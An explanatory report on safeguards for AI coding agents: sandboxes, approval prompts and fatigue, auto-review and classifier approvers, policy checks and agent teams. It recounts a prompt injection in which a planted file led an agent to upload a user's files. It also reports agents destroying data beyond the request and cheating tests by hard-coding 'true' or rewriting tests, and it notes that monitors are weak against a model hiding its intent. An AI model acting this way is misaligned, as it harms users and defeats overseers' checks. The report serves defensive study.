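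In *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks developers should prepare an AI assistant for work as they would a new colleague. Garg observes that people who pair with a new colleague first show them around the codebase, sketch a design together and explain the team's conventions. The same people give an AI assistant a one-line prompt and are annoyed when it builds on the wrong web framework or puts files in the wrong folder. Garg recommends giving the assistant a description of the project, agreeing on a design before asking for code, turning the team's standards into reusable instructions, recording decisions in a document that outlasts the session, and updating all of these when something goes wrong.

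Wynne, writing mainly about Claude Opus 4.5, lists what a human partner provides and asks how much of it an agent can replace. An agent writes decent code, can use many programming languages and is good to think aloud with. But the programmer and the agent don't really take turns any more, and Wynne finds the work "much more like delegation than collaboration". When Wynne tries out ideas on an agent, the creative energy comes only from Wynne. An agent also has no record of where the team has taken shortcuts in the code unless someone has written it down.

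Garg and Wynne disagree more about what to call the work than about the work itself. Garg focuses on what the agent needs to produce suitable code, while Wynne focuses on what the person gets from the exchange. Garg compares AI assistants to "junior developers with infinite energy but zero context", and a good manager would also do nearly everything on Garg's list before delegating. The Microsoft developers similarly regarded the agent more as an assistant than as a colleague. Kumar and colleagues note that, like good engineering managers, the developers tended to hold back detailed advice until they had seen a first attempt.

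The label "pairing" matters if it leads a team to count the agent as the second person. Garg's documents contain only what someone thought to record, while a human navigator may bring up a contract that no document mentions, or know whom to ask.

Garg says the expected gains are not yet validated. One measure Garg proposes, how often developers accept the AI's first attempt, could mislead because it would rise if the code got better but also if people checked it less, as the Saarland students did with Copilot. Garg also suggests tracking the amount of rework after merging, which is harder to improve by checking less.

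### Matching the arrangement to the change

Delegation suits a change when the request can contain everything that matters, a test or a quick look would expose a mistake, and the change is easy to undo. Examples include correcting the misspelled "delivrey", renaming a function and adding missing tests. Watching the agent do such work adds little, but someone still has to review the result, and the reviewer needs to know more about users and other systems as the stakes rise.

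Steering an agent is the better choice when one person has the relevant knowledge but couldn't write all of it down in advance. A developer who has worked on the billing system for years may not think of the contracts when writing the request, but may well remember them when they see the agent apply the new limit to every customer. This works only if the developer reads each step. Someone who plans to look away for twenty minutes would do better to delegate openly and plan a proper review.

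Pairing two people is most useful when each knows something the other doesn't, and they needn't both be programmers. For the late fee, a developer and someone from accounts could settle in half an hour which customers the rule covers, when it starts and what happens to invoices already sent. The developer can then give the agreed rule to an agent. Wynne similarly suggests that people may now pair on larger decisions, such as product priorities or the constraints they set for agents, rather than on what to name a function.

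The evidence for full pairing, with or without an agent, is strongest for junior developers working on complicated code. Pairing also makes sense for a system that several people must be able to repair at short notice, since a delegated change may leave nobody who understands it. Before a risky operation on live data, such as restructuring a customer table, two people can read the plan together, but they still need limits on what the agent can do.

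The main argument against paying two people to work as a pair is that they could get more done separately. In Daryanto's study, students working alone with the assistant finished an average of 1.7 parts of a problem, while pairs sharing the assistant finished 1.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but two students working separately would have finished about 3.4 parts between them. Two professionals who each delegate to several agents would lose even more output by pairing, as long as someone has time to review the agents' work.

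In the 2007 experiment, pairs working on the complex system used 112% more person-hours than individuals, which would add about two and a quarter hours to a two-hour change. Pairing raised juniors' share of correct solutions by about 51 percentage points, so each additional correct solution would take roughly four and a half extra person-hours. That is little work compared with refunding customers and correcting the accounts. But tests and ordinary review would have caught some of the same errors with less work, and seniors spent a similar amount of extra time without producing more correct solutions.

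Partners in a pair are also less independent of each other than an author and a separate reviewer. After two hours together, they may share a wrong assumption, as perhaps happened in the student teams that neglected system testing. Where a standard such as PCI DSS requires a reviewer who is not the author, an auditor could count both partners as authors, so the team would need a third person to review the change.

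## Limiting and approving an agent's actions while it works

An agent takes many actions that nobody looks at until afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes two ways to keep those actions from doing serious damage. People can supervise what an agent does, or engineers can restrict what it can do. It makes sense to start with restrictions because they work equally well when the developer is busy, tired or asleep.

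### Limits that need nobody's attention

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent read files and write inside its working folder but blocks network access by default. If the agent tries to upload a customer list, the upload fails, whether the agent misunderstood its task or followed an attacker's hidden instruction. Anthropic recorded 84% fewer permission prompts after introducing sandboxing, because the agent could run most commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval.

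An agent can't misuse a password or token that it never receives. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) and keeps the user's credentials outside it. For the online version of Claude Code, Anthropic routes version-control commands through a proxy, an intermediate program that checks the token, branch name and destination before allowing a push. An agent working on the online shop could hold a credential that only the test database accepts. A command to empty the live customer table would then fail even if the agent and the developer both believed it was safe.

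Agents that investigate production problems need to see live data but rarely need to change it, so a read-only account is often enough. Read-only access does not protect confidentiality, because an agent that can read customer records can also copy them into a report.

Deletion protection is useful for agents that need write access. Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting, and a delay like Railway's gives users time to cancel a deletion. But an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it. Banning particular commands is weaker than withholding a permission, because a script can delete the same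 files in another way.

Limits also fail when they allow more than their designers realised. Claude Cowork's network rules had to permit traffic to Anthropic's own API. In an attack that outsiders reported, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was permitted. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address also permits everything an agent can do there, and it now rejects requests that carry a key other than the user's.

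If an agent's job requires permission to delete, a limit can't block harmful deletions without also blocking useful ones, so a person or an automated check has to judge each action. More developers seem to rely on this judgement than on limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers in which 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted what the agent could reach.

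### What an approval request leaves out

When an agent needs permission, the harness pauses and shows the proposed command, sometimes with the agent's description of its purpose. The user can usually allow the command once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse it.

Suppose an agent working on the shop asks to run `python cleanup.py`. The request doesn't show what the program deletes, which database it connects to or how many records it affects. Even if the approver opens the file, it might not contain the database's address, which is often in a separate settings file. A request that includes the full command can also be hard to judge. At PocketOS, for example, such a request would have identified the production volume only by a string of letters and digits.

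Data & Society (2026), a research institute, studied people overseeing agents in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and intervene in time. When an agent asks to run `cleanup.py`, the user has control and time to intervene, since nothing happens until they answer. But the request shows them little about the action, and they must also know the shop's systems well enough to recognise a dangerous target.

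*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an approver also has to know what the agent is trying to do and what it has already done, and anticipate what the next action might cause. A developer who comes back from a meeting to a waiting approval request may not remember the agent's goal or its earlier actions.

Allowing all similar commands can remove the approval check entirely. OpenAI's documentation for Codex recommends narrow rules, such as permitting only a project's test command, and warns against permitting anything that begins with `python`, since a Python program can do almost anything. Many users choose broad rules anyway. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter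 of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses approval.

### What 203 developers reported

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed people who already used coding agents, half of them daily. It asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet, outside services or connected tools.

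The table compares groups of respondents.

| Group | Number | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 105 | 61% |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 97 | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 147 | 70% |
| Knew of none | 46 | 43% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and the others could easily be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a link between the two habits. Careful code reviewers could be considerably more careful about the agent's actions, or somewhat less. Still, given the 61% figure, a team can't assume that a colleague who reads every diff also reads every command.

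More surprisingly, respondents who knew of an incident had about 2.8 times the odds of approving requests without close review as those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.8. The researchers adjusted this estimate for how respondents had joined the survey and for how often and how long they had used agents, because developers who use agents a lot may hear of more incidents and face more requests. People who work on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. Knowing that agents can cause harm doesn't seem to be enough to make people read requests closely.

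The 56% of respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to give unchecked approval to four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that people who like to check details both inspect diffs and review actions more closely.

In one survey, developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Whether anyone on a team looks closely at an agent's security work may therefore depend mostly on who is running the agent. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of using other safeguards to compensate.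 The researchers advise teams to agree on permissions together rather than leave them to individual habit.

People mostly interrupted agents because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened to stop the agent from running a risky or destructive command, perhaps because such commands are rare or people don't notice them.

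Respondents wanted agents to check in at similar points. Of those surveyed, 57% wanted agents to pause when an instruction was ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Respondents who had corrected misunderstandings were more likely than others to want the agent to ask about ambiguous instructions (66% against 40%). Those who had stopped an agent from going beyond the request were more likely to want to be told when it departed from its plan (59% against 34%).

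The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, not on observation of their work. Approving an action without close review is often sensible, such as when an agent requests permission to open a familiar documentation page. The researchers did not ask whether any approval had led to harm, or about rules that approve commands in advance. The sample was not random, and they discarded 251 responses because people had finished too quickly, which may have removed some honest answers along with careless or automated ones. They tested hundreds of possible associations and corrected for this, but they describe the study as exploratory.

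### Why people stop reading the requests

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating a process leaves people with the hardest part of it, monitoring a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching its failures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reviews later research which found that people monitor automation less closely when they have other tasks, as developers do when they start an agent and turn to other work.

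People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. With coding agents, this is known as *approval fatigue*. Showing people a permission request also doesn't ensure that they understand it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. That rate alone doesn't show fatigue, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

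The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts, they would make up more of the later group, which could explain part of the fall.

The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so engineers may catch a command aimed at their own database more often than 13.6% of the time. But the test commands were meant to be obvious, and real ones may look as harmless as `python cleanup.py`.

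Experienced users let actions run without approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's usage study, people who had completed around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Interruptions show only the problems people notice, and Anthropic warns that problems get harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents together.

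### A second agent as the approver

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which has a second agent answer approval requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex. The main agent runs freely inside its sandbox. When it requests to act outside the sandbox, such as by reaching a new website or writing to another folder, the second agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect. If the second agent refuses, the main agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the turn.

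The reviewer is separate from the main agent because developers have trained the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a refusal as another obstacle to overcome. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

OpenAI illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The other 720 needed permission. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would have had to review all 720 actions under manual approval.

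The saving is large, but the three requests are those that the reviewer refused and the agent found no alternative to, which are not necessarily the most dangerous of the 10,000. Auto-review may approve a deletion if the user explicitly asks for it, so a user who names the wrong table might not get a chance to correct the mistake. The late-fee change is an ordinary file edit, so it would probably be among the 9,280 actions that no one reviews.

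Trębacz and colleagues tested what the reviewer misses by giving it synthetic cases of an overeager agent, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 90.3% of them. If this rate also holds in real use, and all seven refusals in the illustration were correct, there would have been about 7.75 dangerous requests. Roughly 0.75 would therefore get through for every 10,000 actions, or 75 in a million. The real figure could be lower, because some refusals may have been false alarms, or higher, because real cases may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

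Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Their testers misled it into approving commands. It also offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's auto mode does a similar job with a classifier, but the two reviewers receive different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's and agent's messages, along with commands and their results, and can look up missing facts itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The engineers removed the agent's explanations so that they could not influence the classifier to make a bad decision. They also removed command results because attackers can hide instructions there. As a result,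 if an agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

The available tests give these results.

| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
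| Auto mode, first version | 52 real overeager actions by Claude | 83% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 89% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 93% |
| Human testers | Dangerous commands from the same experiment | 13.6% |

Only the third and fifth rows use the same test, so the table doesn't show whether OpenAI's reviewer or Anthropic's is better. The 83% figure is the only one based entirely on real mistakes, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%. When the first version let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can erase earlier versions of the work. The models that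 Yang and colleagues tested as approvers had a similar weakness.

In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who pays as little attention to each prompt as these testers did therefore adds almost no protection beyond auto mode.

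Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose the mode. One engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that they switch back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will involve riskier work.

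Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes production changes themselves, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice could still be right if engineers who know the system, have a stake in the outcome and see only a few requests are much better approvers than paid testers, but Anthropic did not test such engineers.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

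Mitchell and colleagues doubt that human approval can remain reliable if companies simply add it to ever more capable agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, people practise less and lose touch with the details. After long stretches of harmless requests, they start to approve by habit. Then, in the rare emergency that calls for expert judgement, they lack both the skill and the knowledge of the situation. Companies may make this worse by training models on user approval, because a tired person who approves a confident, easy-to-skim summary rewards the model for writing more summaries like it.

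This is a position paper, and it doesn't test this chain of events with coding agents. Some of its evidence on declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. People might also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out.

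One answer to the paper is to ask people for approval less often. Someone who sees three requests a day instead of 720 may have the time and curiosity to read each one. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this. They treat expert attention as scarce and recommend reserving it for decisions that need human judgement, with software checking the rest. Anthropic's data offers some support. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people evidently still disagree with agents when given something substantial to consider. But a plan also gives them more to object to, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a small change.

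Reducing the number of requests will not be enough. Even early in their sessions, before habituation could have had much effect, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Bainbridge's point also applies, since someone who sees a dangerous request twice a year gets little practice at refusing one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend that the approver not be someone who benefits from the approval, as a developer with a deadline does.

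### A request that a person can judge

Developers in the survey asked for more than reliability before they would give agents more freedom. Of the 175 answers about this, 59% mentioned clearer limits, a better view of the agent's actions or a way to undo mistakes. The researchers therefore suggest that a request for approval should show what the action would change, but they have not tested whether such previews lead to better decisions.

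Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the shop's old test baskets, which staff created while trying out the checkout page. The agent writes a command that deletes every basket unchanged since 1 September. An ordinary approval prompt would show little more than that command. A more useful prompt, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Clear out the old test baskets" |
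| Command | `DELETE FROM baskets WHERE updated_at < '2026-09-01'` |
| Target | The `baskets` table in the **live** shop database |
| Effect | Permanently deletes the matching baskets and any price quotes saved with them |
| Records affected | 48,210 of 61,977 baskets, of which 35 belong to test accounts, and 312 price quotes |
| Way back | Separate copy of both tables, made at 14:02 today; a trial restore took 11 minutes |
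| Not known | Whether the sales team still needs the quotes |
| Choices | Refuse, delete only the 35 test baskets, or run as written |

The approver can see the mistake without knowing the database language. The developer wanted to remove test baskets, but 48,175 of the baskets the command would delete belong to real customers.

Software outside the agent should supply the target, counts and backup details in the approval request. Otherwise, an agent that misidentifies its environment as staging would write "staging" in the request and mislead the approver. The harness can identify the database from the connection and run a read-only query to count the matching records. It should also confirm that the backup exists somewhere the command can't reach.

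Approval should cover only this command and expire after a short time. Customers keep using the shop while the request waits, so the harness should count the records again as part of the deletion and cancel it if the number has changed. If the developer chooses to delete only the 35 test baskets, the agent has to submit a new command with its own preview.

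## Checks that a machine can carry out

A finished change may not work even if a person approved every command the agent ran. Before anyone reads the change, software can compare it with a standard such as a rule, an expected result or a record of the current system. This is a *mechanical check*, and running it takes no human judgement. Someone has to supply the standard, and most mechanical checks miss any mistake it doesn't cover.

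### What each check compares

Teams usually run the quickest checks first, so that an agent can fix a simple mistake within seconds. The exact order varies, but this one is typical.

| Check | What it compares | What it catches reliably | What someone must have written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and linters | Code with the language's rules and the team's | Text where a number belongs, banned patterns | Type declarations and linter rules |
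| Tests | The program's results with expected results | Changes to any behaviour that a test covers | The expected results |
| Security scans | Code and libraries with known weaknesses | Library versions with published flaws | The lists of flaws and risky patterns |
| Interface compatibility tests | What the new version sends with what other programs expect | Removed or renamed fields | What each program expects |
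| Database migration checks | The migration with a copy of the database and a list of risky commands | Commands that fail on the copy, deleted columns | The list, and a realistic copy |
| Infrastructure plan checks | Infrastructure files with the resources that exist | Resources that the change would destroy | A complete description of the resources |
| Fixed policy rules | Facts about the change with a rule | Every case the rule describes | The rule |
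| Review by another model | The diff with the request and the team's conventions | Nothing with certainty, but often bugs that no rule covers | The request and the conventions |

A type checker examines code without running it. If the shop's code declares the late-fee period as a number, the checker rejects an edit that sets it to the text "fourteen". A linter searches for patterns the team has banned, such as code that reads the customer table without going through an approved module. Neither tool can check whether a late-fee period of fourteen is correct.

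Tests run the code, so they can catch incorrect results, such as a wrong total. Security scanners look for risky patterns, such as a database command built from text that a customer typed, and for libraries with published flaws. Scanners would probably miss a new page that shows every customer's address to anyone who logs in, because the code doesn't record who should see the addresses.

A change can pass all of its own system's tests and still break a program elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse's software reads a field called `delivery_status`. If the warehouse team has a compatibility test for this field, the test fails when an agent renames the field. A spreadsheet that someone in accounts fills from the same data probably has no such test. Compatibility tests also tend to check format more than meaning, so they can miss a change from pre-tax to after-tax prices in a field that keeps its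 name and type.

Software can check a database migration by running it on a copy of the database and scanning the migration's code for dangerous commands. The copy needs realistic data, because a migration that makes phone numbers compulsory will work on an empty database but fail in production if some customers never gave a number. A migration that deletes a column of old notes will work on any copy, so only the scan would flag it, and the scan can't show whether anyone still reads the notes.

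Policy rules concern facts about a change, such as which files it touches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. One of the benchmark's checks limits which files an agent may edit and how many lines it may change, so an agent fails if it fixes a bug but also rewrites unrelated code.

A second model can flag problems that no rule describes, because it was trained on large amounts of other code. But it may give different results for the same diff on different runs, so its approval is weaker evidence than a passing test of the same behaviour.

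### A rename that would delete a database

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up the names in the shop's infrastructure files. The database has the label `main`, and the agent changes it to something more descriptive:

```diff
-resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
+resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   identifier = "shop-orders"
```

Only the infrastructure software uses the label. The database's actual name, `shop-orders`, stays the same. A reviewer would probably think the edit was cosmetic, and the linters and the shop's tests would pass.

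Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code program, identifies resources by these labels. It compares the files with its record of what it manages. The record contains a database labelled `main`, which the files no longer mention, so Terraform plans to destroy it. The files describe a database labelled `orders`, which the record doesn't contain, so Terraform plans to create a new, empty one. Before doing either, it prints a plan:

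```text
  # aws_db_instance.main will be destroyed
  # (because aws_db_instance.main is not in configuration)

  # aws_db_instance.orders will be created

  Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A person could stop the change here, but in a large update these lines may be among hundreds of harmless ones. A fixed rule works even if nobody reads the plan. Terraform can export the plan as structured data, and a program such as Open Policy Agent can apply a rule to it:

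```rego
package main

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be destroyed", [r.address])
}
```

The rule checks every resource in the plan. If a resource is a database of this type and its planned actions include deletion, the rule returns an error, and the team's release process does not apply the plan. The rule also catches replacements, because Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation.

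Terraform's own safeguard, a setting called `prevent_destroy`, doesn't help here because it is part of the block labelled `main`. Once the agent has renamed the block, nothing in the files protects the database under its old label.

The agent can fix the mistake by adding a short `moved` block so that Terraform treats `main` and `orders` as the same database. The new plan destroys nothing, so the rule allows it.

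This rule protects only one type of database. It would not have protected the user accounts that an agent destroyed in one session that Tang and colleagues studied, unless someone had also listed the type of store that held them. It would also allow an edit that switches off backups, because that doesn't delete a database. The team has to keep the rule where the agent can't edit it, and apply the exact plan that the rule checked instead of generating a new one.

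### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Passing tests is a lower standard than being good enough to merge into the shared code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score agents' fixes for 500 real issues from open-source projects. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects whether they would merge the fixes.

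The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They weren't told which fixes came from people and which came from models. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled up the models' results to match. After this adjustment, the share of issues for which maintainers would merge the agent's fix was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share for which the fix passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass.

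Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the fix did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a fix was bad than passing them was that it was good. The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

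The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a fix after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The maintainers had no working test system, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 grade newer models directly against maintainers' requirements. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution scores zero if it breaks any requirement a maintainer would insist on, and otherwise earns points for quality. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Some requirements don't appear in the request. For example, the request may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in similar code nearby, and a good engineer would fix both.

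*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests from 87 projects. The typical request was 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changed 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the requests, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts.

These scores show that strong recent models still miss requirements that maintainers care about. They don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current models, and both benchmarks give partial credit, so neither score is the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

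The benchmarks also show that software can check much of a maintainer's judgement once someone has written it down. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a warning through the project's new warning function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would split in two. A maintainer had anticipated this and required the whole warning to go through the function. Writing such requirements is slow. Cognition says the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, far longer than a team could spend on an ordinary change.

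### Tests that the agent wrote or edited

A test is useful partly because it records what someone expected before the change. If the agent that makes the change also writes the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an agent that wrongly applies a fourteen-day payment deadline to every customer will write a test that expects a late fee on day fifteen. The test will pass, but this shows only that the code matches the agent's interpretation.

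Edits to old tests need even more attention. When the agent updates the old late-fee test, it removes the last machine-checkable evidence that somebody chose thirty days. The update may be correct, but the reviewer should see it as a change to the rule, not as routine maintenance.

Agents may also write tests that can't fail. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's new tests on the old code and requiring them to fail. This catches a test that checks nothing, but not one based on the agent's mistake. The fourteen-day test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, even though some customers' contracts promise thirty days.

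A team can get stronger evidence from tests that the agent can't see or change. These tests have to check behaviour that users care about, not one particular way of writing the code. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request can be too strict for judging other solutions, because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change.

### Agents that check one another

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can check less than one agent working alone. In their main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents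 had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

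Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, so they discovered fewer dangerous results. When they discovered one, they were less likely to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part and ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

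Adding review did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the agents review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models but was also unreliable.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coding agent, the safety lead, responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. With both measures, teams caught about as many cases as a single agent with explicit safety instructions. The safety lead restored the testing and fixing that had been missing. The document didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

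On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A team therefore can't assume that a stronger model will close the gap, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another. The two measures together also helped on this second task, though only partly with Opus 4.6.

These results come from tasks where earlier research had already found that teams did worse, and all the models were Anthropic's. Another model labelled the agents' behaviour, and it had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. Still, a company that splits work among agents can easily adopt the remedy of making one agent responsible for running the assembled system before the change is merged. An agent that can edit any file can do more damage, so it should work in a sandbox.

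### The case for doing without human review

Human review can be inconsistent. In a METR study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged, though standards may have changed since then. Requiring human review also means either accepting fewer changes from agents or reading them superficially. A mechanical check applies the same standard to every change, at any hour. When someone finds a new kind of mistake, the team can add a check for it that every later change must pass.

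*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that put this reasoning into practice. In August 2025 it started a new product in which the coding agent Codex would write every line. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven, with each averaging 3.5 merged pull requests a day. If the million lines are spread evenly over the pull requests, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review all the code.

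People could review changes but didn't have to. Agents reviewed each other's work and revised it until all the reviewing agents approved it. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a later podcast interview with Lopopolo, advertises "0% human review".

The team used automated checks of the code's structure instead of reading the code. It divided the code into layers and wrote linters and tests that reject any dependency running in the wrong direction. The linters' error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them when it needs them. For each change, an agent can start a separate copy of the product, operate it as a user would, and read its logs. It can also record a video of a bug, fix the bug, and record a second video showing the fix.

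Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work, but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces less. The policy also depends on mistakes being easy to undo, which they usually are in an internal product but not in billing.

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a "software factory" at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems. The factory's rules forbid people to write or review code. At first, its agents cheated on narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". Agents could also rewrite tests stored with the code to make them pass.

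In response, the team wrote *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Agents run the software through the scenarios many times, and a model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of these runs that would probably satisfy the user. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, an expensive but effective way to find faults.

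StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build simulated copies and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each copy with the real service until it stops finding differences. A copy could still differ in a way that nobody tested, or become outdated when the real service changes.

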